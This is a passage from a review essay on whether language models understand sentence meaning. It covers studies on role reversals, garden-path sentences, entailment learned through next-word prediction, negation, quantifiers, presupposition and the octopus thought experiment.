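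Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models lack a real understanding of language. They suggest that the models may be missing a compositional operator, a step that combines words into larger units and determines grammar and meaning together. Such a step would let a system get from "Lucy was deceived by Mary" to "Mary deceived Lucy" whatever the names and the verb, while a system without it would have to rely on patterns that often accompany right answers. They compare a model without this step to a painter who can reproduce a face from photographs without knowing the person. Some of the errors do look strange. Given that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, Gemini gave no definite answer on whether Franck was read to, citing a lack of information about John's reading material.

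### Scoring the people and the models again

Four other researchers reanalysed the study in a preprint, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), and then in an expanded journal version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the original scores were too high for people and too low for models.

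They gave the same items to 120 new participants. Half saw the statement and the question together, as in the original study, and got 85.2 percent right. The other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared, and got 73.0 percent right. The best models of 2023, GPT-4 and Falcon, had scored 81 and 76 percent with one-word answers, which is between the scores of the two groups.

The 85.2 percent is also lower than the original 90 percent. Rakshit and colleagues attribute the difference to two very easy attention checks ("The door is red. In this context, is the door red?"), which they say the original team counted in its accuracy figure. The original paper states that its analyses excluded the checks. Even if a twentieth of the counted trials had been checks that everyone passed, removing them would lower the figure only from 90 percent to about 89.5. Ordinary differences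 between groups of participants are a more likely explanation.

Rakshit and colleagues consider the harder condition more natural. They argue that listeners rarely get to replay a sentence, and that readers mostly go back when they have failed to understand. People who can see the statement search it for the answer, they say, which is closer to solving a puzzle. That is a fair description of how most readers handle a sentence with five names and three kisses. But looking back is also an ordinary part of reading, and a tenant who understands a lease may still check it before answering a question about it. The harder condition also tests memory, since a person may understand a sentence and then forget which of five people kissed whom.

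It is also unclear whether the models should be compared with people who could reread the statement or with people who could not. A chatbot has the whole text available when it answers, which favours the first comparison. However, a network of this type processes text from left to right, and its internal states for the statement do not change when the question arrives. It can use those states to answer, but it cannot process the statement again in light of the question.

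The choice of condition makes no difference for newer systems. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that writes out reasoning before it answers, got every item right, as did GPT-5.

The reanalysis also challenges the scoring of the 840 free answers. In the preprint, two coders found that the original team had scored 25 percent of them too harshly or incorrectly. For the journal version, the researchers recruited 350 people to judge the answers, and overruled an original score only if at least 80 percent of an answer's judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 answers from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, which raised the models' accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

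Some of the original scores were plain mistakes. The original team marked Falcon's "Yes, Andrew was laughed at by Molly" wrong although the expected answer was "yes". Other claimed errors are less convincing. Goldberg and colleagues say that one of Llama's answers was wrongly scored. Llama correctly says that nobody kissed Mary, but explains that Mary was "the recipient of the kisses" and therefore was not kissed. In the item, Mary did the kissing. The explanation reverses the roles, which is what the test was meant to detect, so the original team had good reason to mark the answer wrong. On about 38 percent of the answers, the new judges did not agree enough to confirm or overrule the score.

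### Does a kiss go both ways?

Forty percent of the items ask about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people often do to each other. For example, if Mary kissed Alice, the expected answer to "Did anyone kiss Mary?" is "no", because the text doesn't mention anyone kissing her. Participants made more errors on these items in the original study and in both conditions of the new one. Bard and Gemini, the weakest models, also did worse on them, and Llama's preference for the expected answer was weaker.

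Rakshit and colleagues interpret this as a shared sensitivity to pragmatics. They think people and models both add what a situation normally involves. The errors are alike, but their causes may differ. Kisses in ordinary text are often mutual, so a model that relied only on associations between words would make the same mistakes. The result still weakens the original claim that the models' errors are distinctly non-human. Dentella and colleagues themselves mention the mutual sense of "kiss" to explain why some people gave the unexpected answer, and the same allowance should apply to the models.

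### Is an operation missing?

The strongest evidence against the claim that these models lack an operation for working out who did what to whom comes from Llama-2-70B-chat. In the original study it answered 66 percent of the questions correctly. Rakshit and colleagues instead compared the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" after each item, and the expected answer was the more probable one on all 40. A bias towards "yes" could not produce that result, since half the expected answers are "no". If the network lacked the operation, it should have failed on both measures. Its lower score in conversation more likely came from how it produced answers. The software may have picked words at random according to their probabilities, and the model also wrote long explanations in which it could make mistakes. Earlier questions and answers also seem to have stayed in its context, and a repeated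 question can look like a hint that the first answer was wrong.

A perfect score on 40 items does not show that the network combines meanings the way people do, because it could have learned a narrower procedure for active and passive sentences. That is a more modest objection than claiming it has no such procedure.

Neither side's results isolate the effect of pretraining, because all the models in both studies were post-trained, including the Llama model that scored perfectly on the probability measure. Dentella and colleagues defend their method by arguing that the models were trained to answer questions. This is true of chatbots, but next-token pretraining only teaches a model to continue text. Post-training could have caused the long, muddled explanations, and it could equally have taught o1-mini to work through the names one at a time. The obvious next step would be to repeat the probability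 measurement on the base version of Llama-2-70B.

### Garden paths and other hard sentences

Other researchers have compared base and post-trained models on more difficult sentences, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Readers tend to think at first that the man hunted the deer. When they reach "ran", which needs a subject, they have to reinterpret "the deer". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. Afterwards, readers often believe both that the deer ran and that the man hunted it.

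*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on four types of garden-path sentence and three other difficult structures. Each participant read one sentence, a word every half second, and then had five seconds to answer one question. The models were first given a few worked examples with other sentences. Each hard sentence had an easier counterpart, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted." The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its first four rows are garden paths. GPT-5 was set to low reasoning effort.

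| Hard sentence and question | People | Llama 90B, base | GPT-5 | GPT-5, easier counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? (No) | 13.3 | 25 | 32 | 27 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? (No) | 18.5 | 40 | 45 | 80 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? (No) | 29.7 | 29 | 45 | 53 |
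| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? (No) | 41.7 | 39 | 65 | 98 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. Can you ignore head injuries? (Yes) | 28.0 | 43 | 83 | 94 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. Who did the student like? (The teacher) | 32.3 | 88 | 98 | 95 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. Did the barber climb the mountain? (No) | 36.9 | 93 | 100 | 100 |

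GPT-5 averaged 93.7 percent on the last three structures, compared with 32.4 percent for people. On the garden paths, GPT-5 averaged only 46.8 percent and people averaged 25.8 percent. GPT-5's garden-path average rose to about 88 percent with high reasoning effort, so the lower score does not show the limit of what the system can do.

Garden paths don't fully explain the low score either. GPT-5 did even worse on the easier version of the deer sentence, which has no garden path. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) acknowledge in an earlier study, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, that the accurate answer to the question about the deer is "not necessarily". They count "no" as right, but "yes" is a reasonable guess about a man who is hunting near a deer. The item about the lights is also debatable, since a policeman who saw that the lights were off arguably did see the lights.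 The items about the houses and the chef are better tests. GPT-5 did well on their easier versions, and the garden path lowered its scores by 35 and 33 points.

The earlier study also avoided the ambiguous question in one task, where models had to split each sentence in two. The correct split of the deer sentence was "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models were right more than 90 percent of the time on sentences without a garden path, and every model did worse on sentences with one. The garden-path effect in models is therefore real, but smaller than their answers to yes-or-no questions suggest.

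The models' lead over people also needs careful interpretation, because people had only one chance at the sentence and five seconds to answer. On most rows they scored well below the 50 percent they would get by guessing, even on the sentence about the banker and the barber, which most readers could follow at leisure. Time pressure alone does not explain these low scores, since people in the earlier study had the same timing and got 95.4 percent right on easy questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" But the answer to that question is "yes", while the answer in five of the seven rows above is "no". People who see only one item may lean towards "yes", which would lower their scores on those five rows.

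The base Llama model provides the best evidence so far that pretraining alone can teach a model to work out who did what to whom. It got 88 percent on the nested sentences about the man, the teacher and the student, and its instruction-tuned version got 90. Knowing which words often occur together would not help with these sentences, because any of the people in them could plausibly like or call any other. Further training matters more for some other models. The base version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma was right on only 31 percent of the easier chef sentences, compared with 95 percent for the tuned version. On the nested sentences, however, tuning lowered Gemma's score from 38 to 14 percent. Because tuning can change scores this much in either direction, it is risky to infer from one model's answers what pretraining did or did not teach it.

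The earlier study also found that as OLMo-7B trained on more text during pretraining, its ranking of the sentences by difficulty became more like the human ranking. Instruction tuning made little difference to this similarity in the models tested. Amouyal and colleagues found that larger models also tended to rank the seven structures more as people do. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.93, though a correlation over seven structures can change a lot if two of them swap ranks.

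Most models do worse on the hard sentence than on its counterpart, as people are expected to, but the weakest models do badly on both and the strongest do well on both. The researchers conjecture that nested sentences strain working memory, of which models have more than people, while garden paths require a reader to discard an interpretation. That would fit how these networks process text, since the states they compute at "the deer" don't change when "ran" arrives. If so, writing out reasoning helps GPT-5 because it lets the model restate the sentence and start again.

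### When the cocktail blends the bartender

In the deer sentence, common sense supports the wrong interpretation. People in the earlier study did better on sentences where it did not, such as "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods." *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) uses sentences in which grammar and common sense conflict, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender." A reader who relies on plausibility will think the bartender did the blending. People rely on plausibility more when they are under strain, so the researchers mixed sums into the sentences ("The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender") and had seven post-trained models solve the sums while reading.

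OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini stayed near 100 percent accuracy throughout, but on most sentence types they did slightly worse on implausible sentences when they also had to calculate. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped much more. The other four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, did worse on implausible sentences even when they were told to ignore the numbers, so the presence of the numbers seems to affect them more than the calculation does.

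When people also had to do sums, their accuracy fell from 92 to 75 percent on implausible sentences and from 95 to 82 percent on plausible ones. The gap between the two grew from about 3 points to 6, but only 14 of 33 participants passed the screening, and the researchers did not test whether the change was significant.

The near-perfect scores are inflated, because the researchers excluded sentence types that a model could not handle even without sums. Still, a system that consistently answers that the cocktail did the blending cannot be relying on which words usually go together. Under the double load, the three OpenAI models that showed the effect had the most trouble with passives and with sentences about giving something to someone or doing something for someone. Small words such as "by", "to" and "for" mark the roles in these sentences, and Emura and Sugawara suggest that the models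 neglect them when given another task at the same time.

### Filling in words that are not there

Sometimes a reader has to supply part of a sentence. In "Ann ordered soup and Ben salad", the reader must carry over only the verb "ordered" to the second half. Linguists call this gapping. In sluicing, a whole clause is missing, as in "Someone phoned, but I don't know who". Hwang (2026), in *Acta Psychologica*, compared ten recent models with 94 people on five such phenomena. Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical and whether they could have a given interpretation.

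Overall, the models seemed to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and possible interpretations from impossible ones. But on infrequent patterns, such as gapping and sluicing, they often rejected grammatical sentences and accepted impossible interpretations, while people clearly made both distinctions. Larger models appeared to judge grammaticality better, but neither size nor reasoning ability improved interpretation.

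The models generally made the distinctions, so Hwang goes too far in taking the results to support the view that current models lack linguistic competence. But their dependence on frequency suggests that they learned these patterns one at a time from examples and have less of a general rule for restoring missing words than speakers do. The split between judging and interpreting also resembles the results for "let alone", where saved versions of a base model showed that it learned the form long before the meaning.

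It is surprising that reasoning didn't help with gapping, since it raised GPT-5's garden-path scores by about 40 points and o1-mini got all the kissing and deceiving items right. But reasoning through a chain of names works because every name is on the page. Interpreting a gapped sentence requires the right rule for which missing words English allows a reader to restore, and a model that reasons from the wrong rule will reach the wrong interpretation.

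### Word order in the brain and in the network

Two systems can give the same answer while representing the sentence differently. *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025; revised in 2026 for *eLife*) used brain scans to look for such a difference. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a scanner, in six sets of 18 that shared most of their words. One set began with "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and in some variants the cameraman and the director swapped roles.

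For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were and how similar a computer model's representations were. If the model represents meaning as the brain does, the two measures should correlate across pairs.

Over all 5,778 pairs, every type of model correlated positively with the brain, but this is a weak result because most of those pairs have different words. The informative comparisons are the 918 pairs from within a set. On these, a model that averaged word meanings and ignored order correlated at −0.204 with the brain's language network. Five transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, averaged −0.045. A hybrid model that labels who did what and then compares the words role by role reached 0.070. The transformers represented sentences with swapped roles as more similar than the brain did.

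The hybrid clearly did better than the transformers, as the researchers had predicted in their preregistration. But a correlation of 0.070 accounts for only about half a percent of the variation, so none of the models explains much of the brain data. People's ratings of how similar the sentences were had almost no correlation with the scans. The researchers think this may be because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. A reviewer of *When word order matters* pointed out that the correlations for the role-based models were most noticeable in the visual cortex, so the appearance of the sentences may have contributed. The researchers replied that the ranking of the models stays the same after they control for visual similarity.

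The transformers' scores come from vectors, lists of numbers that summarise a whole sentence, rather than from the models' written output. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate how similar two sentences from the same set were, its ratings correlated 0.838 with people's, compared with 0.639 for the transformers' vectors and 0.698 for the hybrid. Fodor and colleagues stress that transformers may still have information about roles, and that the results show only that they do not combine it with word meanings into a summary like the brain's. The hybrid itself relies on a transformer's information about roles, because GPT-4 supplied its labels for who did what to whom.

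## Entailment, negation and quantifiers: can prediction teach sentence meaning?

The sentence "Ann praised Ben" entails "Somebody praised Ben", meaning that the first cannot be true unless the second is. Many philosophers and linguists treat the ability to recognise entailment as a large part of knowing what sentences mean. Ordinary text doesn't mark which sentences entail which, so a base model can learn about entailment only from what people choose to write next.

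### What can follow "I have two cats"

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* that after "I have two cats", the sentence "I don't have a cat" is unlikely because it contradicts the first. "I have a cat" is also unlikely, because the reader already knows it. "One is orange" is plausible because it is consistent and new. A good predictor has to give both the contradiction and the repetition low probabilities. Most pairs of sentences never occur, so it can't rely on remembered pairs and needs some general way to track what a writer is already committed to.

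The linguist Zellig Harris suggested in 1954 that patterns in where words occur could serve as data for a theory of meaning. Critics reply that meaning relates sentences to the world, and that text contains only the sentences. Proofs also show that some meanings cannot be learned from form alone. Entailment is a more promising case because it is a relation between sentences.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned the idea into a theorem. They imagine that all text comes from "Gricean" speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who say what they believe, try to inform their listeners and don't waste words. A speaker with beliefs w who has already said x goes on to say y with a probability that depends on two things:

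P(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α · information(y | x, w) − cost(y))

The information is how much y raises the listener's confidence that w is the true state, measured on a logarithmic scale. It is zero if the listener has already learned the same thing from x. The cost increases with the length of y, and α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. A language model is trained on text without access to w. That text comes from many speakers with different beliefs, so an ideal model's probabilities are averages over all of them.

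Let P(xy) be the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and P(x, end) the probability that it stops after x. The test for entailment is:

score(x, y) = log [P(xy) / P(x, end)] − log [P(yy) / P(y, end)]

A score of zero means that x entails y. If x entails y, adding y after x tells the listener nothing new, so only the effort of saying y determines how much less likely the speaker is to add it than to stop. Repeating y also adds nothing and takes the same effort, so the two ratios are equal and their logarithms cancel. If x does not entail y, speakers who believe y have a reason to add it and speakers who disbelieve it avoid it, so the ratios will normally differ.

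With invented numbers, the test works like this for a poodle owner:

| First sentence | Next sentence | Probability of the next sentence | Probability that the text ends instead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She owns a poodle. | She owns a dog. | 1/10,000 | 1/10 | 1/1,000 |
| She owns a dog. | She owns a dog. | 1/20,000 | 1/20 | 1/1,000 |
| She owns a dog. | She owns a poodle. | 1/400 | 1/20 | 1/20 |
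| She owns a poodle. | She owns a poodle. | 1/10,000 | 1/10 | 1/1,000 |

"She owns a poodle. She owns a dog." scores log₂(1/1,000) − log₂(1/1,000) = 0, so owning a poodle entails owning a dog. The reverse order scores log₂(1/20) − log₂(1/1,000) = log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, so owning a dog does not entail owning a poodle. The formula includes the repeated sentences to cancel out the effect of the effort of writing a sentence. Without them, a long sentence might look redundant merely because people rarely write it.

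The theorem assumes that speakers never repeat themselves, listeners take in everything the first time, and the model's probabilities are perfect. The last assumption is demanding because the test depends on how likely people are to write "She owns a dog. She owns a dog." Almost nobody does, so a real model has little data for estimating that probability. Counting sentences in a corpus is also impractical. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that sentences of four words would take about 10 billion training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would take some ten million times as much text as GPT-3 had.

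The theorem also needed a correction, because the score can be near zero when y almost contradicts x. In that case, y is very informative when said by the few speakers who could say it truthfully, but everyone else avoids saying it. These two effects can cancel out in the average.

A simple model based on three-word sequences separated entailed from non-entailed pairs fairly well in an artificial language with seven possible utterances and three possible states of the world. The researchers doubted that the neural models of 2022 could do the same for English.

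### The test works, but backwards

Two years later, Merrill, Linzen, Wu and two colleagues tried it on six families of models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They used the models' probabilities to compute the score for pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailment or not. The scores distinguished the two groups well above chance on all the general collections of sentence pairs. But entailed pairs had higher scores, whereas the theory predicts lower ones. In real models, a sentence entailed by the previous one is relatively likely to come next.

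Entailment tended to be easier to detect in models that predicted web text better. In saved versions of Pythia-12B, the entailment signal rose sharply after about a billion tokens of training. Pythia-12B is a base model, so the signal doesn't depend on instruction tuning or human feedback.

One explanation for the reversal is that people are more redundant than Gricean speakers. The researchers searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that the five preceding sentences already entailed. These made up between 0.24 and 1.88 percent of sentences, depending on the source, while a Gricean speaker would produce at most about 0.005 percent. About 44 percent of them repeated an earlier statement, and another 36 percent were summaries or conclusions. For example, one restaurant reviewer complains at length that the oysters were watery and tasted of salt, then concludes that they were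 disappointing.

Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the reversal. If writers repeat themselves in case a reader misses something, then stating the first sentence several times should remove the reason for more repetition and bring back the original direction. Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried this, and the test still worked only backwards. They prefer an explanation based on summaries and conclusions. A reader accepts a conclusion more easily after hearing the reasons, so the cost of saying y should depend on what came before. If Δ(x, y) is the amount by which x lowers the cost of y, the test measures

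score(x, y) = original score + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

and a large Δ(x, y) can push the score of an entailed pair above that of an unrelated one. This could be right, but nobody has yet measured Δ independently, and the account doesn't say in advance when it will be large.

Alternatively, a model could favour entailed sentences without keeping track of what follows from what, because an entailed sentence usually stays on the same subject and brings in few new words, while an unrelated one adds something unexpected. The researchers showed that the score predicts entailment better than sentence length alone does, but this doesn't rule out that explanation.

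Their artificial test sentences are more informative because they control the wording:

| First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | I saw James and Olivia. | Original |
| At least two of the crops failed. | At least one of the crops failed. | At least three of the crops failed. | Mostly original |
| Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Olivia was seen. | Reversed |
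| All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | None of the crops failed. | Reversed |
| Liam baked Noah a cake. | Liam baked a cake. | Liam baked Noah. | Reversed |

The reversed results for "none" and for baking Noah are hardly surprising, since the first alternative contradicts the preceding sentence and the second is absurd. In the sets with "or" and with numbers, the alternative is a sensible new claim in nearly the same words. The theory was designed for such cases, and the direction it originally predicted mostly holds there. The passive sentences are the real exception, and shared words can't explain them because both continuations repeat one name. A model may, however, prefer the name it read last.

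The reversal therefore seriously weakens the formula as a description of how people write. If researchers change a rule's sign after seeing the results, the rule may be a useful regularity, but it no longer follows from the theory. Merrill, Wu and colleagues also admit that the models' own errors could have caused the reversal. These networks readily copy earlier text and may greatly overestimate how often people repeat themselves. The more general claim, that entailment leaves traces in text which a predictor can pick up, does not depend on the formula. The 2022 paper proves that some test for entailment in text must exist as long as differences in meaning affect what people write at all. It does not show how to find the test or guarantee that a computer could run it in a reasonable time.

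### "A robin is not a tree"

Negation is a harder case because one short word reverses the truth of a sentence without changing its subject matter. Early results were poor. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) gave BERT, which fills in hidden words, sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and compared the probabilities of "bird" and "tree". BERT gave the true ending the higher probability every time. When she added "not", the same ending still had the higher probability, so BERT was wrong on every negated sentence.

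People show a similar insensitivity to "not", but only briefly. Ettinger took the sentences from a 1983 experiment on the N400, an electrical brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and is usually stronger for unexpected words. In that experiment, the response to "bird" and "tree" also did not adjust for "not". People who have time to think know that a robin is not a tree.

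Writers seldom have a reason to say that a robin is not a tree, because they mostly deny things a reader might otherwise believe. On a small set of more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", the larger BERT preferred the true ending for all the negated items. Ettinger thinks such statements are more common in the training text. That explanation fits the results, and it is also what one should expect from a system that learns which sentences people write rather than which are true.

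Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found the same weakness on a larger scale. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". To see whether this came from a shortage of negated sentences, they trained a new BERT on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. From a statement that something was good, the model should have been able to infer that it was not bad. It recalled 90 percent of the statements it had seen but got only 20 percent of the new ones right. After further training on judging statements true or false, it was right every time. They took this as a sign that pretraining is bad at teaching negation. But judging a statement true or false is easier than filling a blank, and a corpus with only two sentence patterns gives a model few of the clues that ordinary text contains.

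### What newer models do with "not"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six models that predict the next token, including the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In a typical item, the model reads "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and should prefer "mammal" to "frog". The models chose correctly 92 to 97 percent of the time without the "not", but only 45 to 58 percent of the time with it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

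The results look very different when measured by whether "not" shifts a model's preference in the right direction. Suppose a model gives "frog" 16 times the probability of "mammal" without "not", and only twice the probability with it. The model still favors the wrong word, but by much less. By this measure, the models responded correctly to "not" in 95 to 98 percent of cases.

That measure is generous. If "not" merely lowered a model's confidence, the preference for "frog" would also shrink, so a model could score well without processing the negation correctly. Better evidence comes from inside the networks. When Zhou and colleagues disabled the attention components (the parts that carry information from one word to another) in the later layers, accuracy on the negated sentences rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent for Llama and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent for Mistral. Lower confidence alone would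 not explain why disabling part of the network helps. The researchers conclude that middle layers compute what "not an amphibian" allows, and that later layers then override the result with words that often occur near "amphibian". They chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences they tested on, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated, and even the improved models got about a third of the items wrong.

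The middle layers did seem to form something like a negative concept. For "not gas", they promoted the word "solid". An automatic check found words of this kind for more than 80 percent of the items, but it searched the top ten words at each of nine layers, so many of the matches could be due to chance. In saved versions of OLMo 2, accuracy on negated sentences dropped early in pretraining, then partly recovered with further training and levelled off, so the problem with negation comes from pretraining itself.

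Later training doesn't reliably stop models from ignoring negation either. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight post-trained models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and, separately, "What is not the capital of Spain?" Of the questions a model answered correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37 to 71 percent of the time. The rate was about 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

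These questions are very strange. Almost anything is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a helpful person might assume that the "not" was a slip and say "Madrid". The researchers had the questions checked for grammar and clarity, with instructions to ignore whether anyone would naturally ask them. We would want to see how people answer these questions before concluding that the models do worse than people.

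Two further findings suggest that these errors are not just helpful corrections of a supposed slip in the question. The models tend to have a default answer to negated questions, such as "Paris" for capitals, and they do especially badly when that default is the answer they should avoid. On one test set, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on 53 percent of ordinary items but only 34 percent of these. A person correcting a supposed slip would have no reason to treat the two cases differently. Yoon and colleagues also found that, inside the networks, "not" reduces attention to words that bring up the original answer. In one important component of Gemma, that attention fell from 36 to 9 percent when the model succeeded, but only from 38 to 17 percent when it failed.

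The two groups disagree about the mechanism. Zhou and colleagues think the networks mainly build a representation of the negated concept, but a separate shortcut overrides it. Yoon and colleagues think the networks suppress the original answer and promote a favoured alternative, sometimes too weakly. Both groups agree that "not" has a systematic effect in roughly the right direction, which was not true of BERT in the robin examples. But the models are less reliable than a human speaker, who follows the "not" however strongly the other words suggest "frog".

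Training can teach a model some of that reliability. Yoon and colleagues used one set of factual questions to train Gemma to make larger corrections when it was more confident of its original answer. The share of changed answers rose from 58 to 97 percent on that set and from 47 to 85 percent on five others, including questions about pictures. This small amount of training probably strengthened an existing ability rather than teaching the model negation from nothing. Models also seem to recognise negation more easily than they work out which part of the sentence it affects. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that models given a few examples in the prompt could to some extent identify negative words and the part of the sentence they apply to, but the internal signal for the affected part was harder to find.

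### Few postmen carry oil

Quantifiers such as "all", "most" and "few" indicate how much two sets overlap. "All postmen carry mail" means that the set of postmen lies within the set of people who carry mail. "Few postmen carry oil" means that the number of postmen who carry oil is below some standard that depends on the context. As with "not", changing one short word can make a true sentence false.

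In 2022, James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen tested language models on 960 sentences from an earlier brain study, such as "Most postmen carry mail" and "Few postmen carry oil". They counted a model as right about "few" if it made "oil" more probable than "mail" after "Few postmen carry". Larger models were right about "few" less often than smaller ones, though they did better on "most".

Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed the same probabilities and showed that the result is weak evidence about how models handle "few". When he removed the quantifier and compared "postmen carry mail" with "postmen carry oil", the curves looked almost identical. Larger models had just learned more about what postmen carry. A better test keeps the final word the same and changes the quantifier. A model that understands the quantifiers should give "mail" a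 lower probability when "few" replaces "most". Larger models did better on this test, so the supposed decline disappeared. But even GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, reached only about 61 percent, where guessing would give 50.

The low score is also hard to interpret. "Few postmen carry mail" is false, but people write many false sentences, and one that begins "Few postmen carry" is most likely about something postmen might be expected to carry. A model can therefore predict text well without giving "oil" a high probability. The sentences about failed crops partly avoid this problem because they compare claims about the same event, and there Llama-2-70B's probabilities did distinguish "some" from "none" after "all". But that contrast is easy, and both sets of results come from models that are now several generations old.

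### Does Theo have a wife?

Sentences also have presuppositions, which are things the speaker takes for granted. "Theo's wife will phone" presupposes that Theo has a wife, and most readers take "If Theo is late, his wife will phone" to presuppose the same thing. An influential group of theories predicts that the second sentence presupposes only that if Theo is late, he has a wife. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) describes this mismatch, which linguists call the proviso problem.

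In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026), the BERT-type models RoBERTa and DeBERTa agreed with human judgments on every original example and with the theories on none. Llama agreed with people 74 to 86 percent of the time. The researchers then changed the words that carry the presupposition so that the conclusion no longer followed, much like replacing "his wife" with "his dentist". The models correctly judged that it no longer followed in only 24 to 52 percent of cases. RoBERTa and DeBERTa's perfect agreement with people on the original sentences must therefore have depended largely on the form of the sentence, because a reader who understood "his wife" would not still conclude that Theo has a wife once those words were gone.

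## Recovering what a speaker meant from the words alone

Entailment and negation are relations between sentences, but people use sentences to talk about dogs, bicycles and each other. A model trained only on text is never exposed to the things themselves. Since at least 2020, when two researchers published a thought experiment about an eavesdropping octopus, researchers have disagreed about whether such a model can still learn what people mean.

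### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands who chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has no idea what to say.

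In the argument behind the story, form is whatever anyone can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, above all the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to achieve by speaking. Understanding means working out the intent from the form. The argument also rests on the premise that training text contains only form. If so, nothing in the text shows which forms go with which intents, and a system trained on it cannot learn the relation, however much text there is.

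Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, so their conclusion applies only to pretraining. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from photographs, records of successful conversations, or sentence pairs that people have labelled as entailment. Human feedback on a chatbot's answers is arguably another such source.

Bender and Koller make two claims that are easily confused. One is that a text predictor will eventually say something that reveals its lack of understanding, and this claim looks weaker now than it did. In 2019, GPT-2 answered A's plea about the bear with "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, because people have written a great deal about both. They are not a clean counterexample, since they have had further training, often with images. But Bender and Koller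 could not defend the claim by objecting that the octopus overheard only two people, because they hold that the amount of text makes no difference.

The other claim is that the system would lack meaning however well it did. No test result could refute this, as Bender and Koller's treatment of translation shows. Some programs learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ones trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but one could infer instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who thinks translating well is good evidence of knowing what sentences mean will reject the definition.

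The premise that text contains only form is also open to challenge. Bender and Koller say that a model trained on all public Java code could not learn to run a program, because code doesn't include its own results. Critics pointed out that much of it does, because programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should output. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. That seems too strong. A model that learns how tests relate to programs will predict the tests better, so next-token training encourages it to learn this without developers' help, much as base models picked up traces of entailment from unlabelled text.

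They also argue from the example of children, who learn words by attending to the same thing as an adult and don't pick up a language from television. In one study they cite, Dutch children who chose to watch German programmes did not learn German. This evidence about children leaves open whether a different kind of learner could learn a language with less.

### Meaning as a web of inferences

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the definition. They hold an inferential-role, or conceptual-role, view, in which a word's meaning lies largely in its connections to other words and in the conclusions it allows people to draw. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who point out that nobody has perceived justice, a prime number or a quark. People learn such words mainly through other words, and text is full of connections between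 words.

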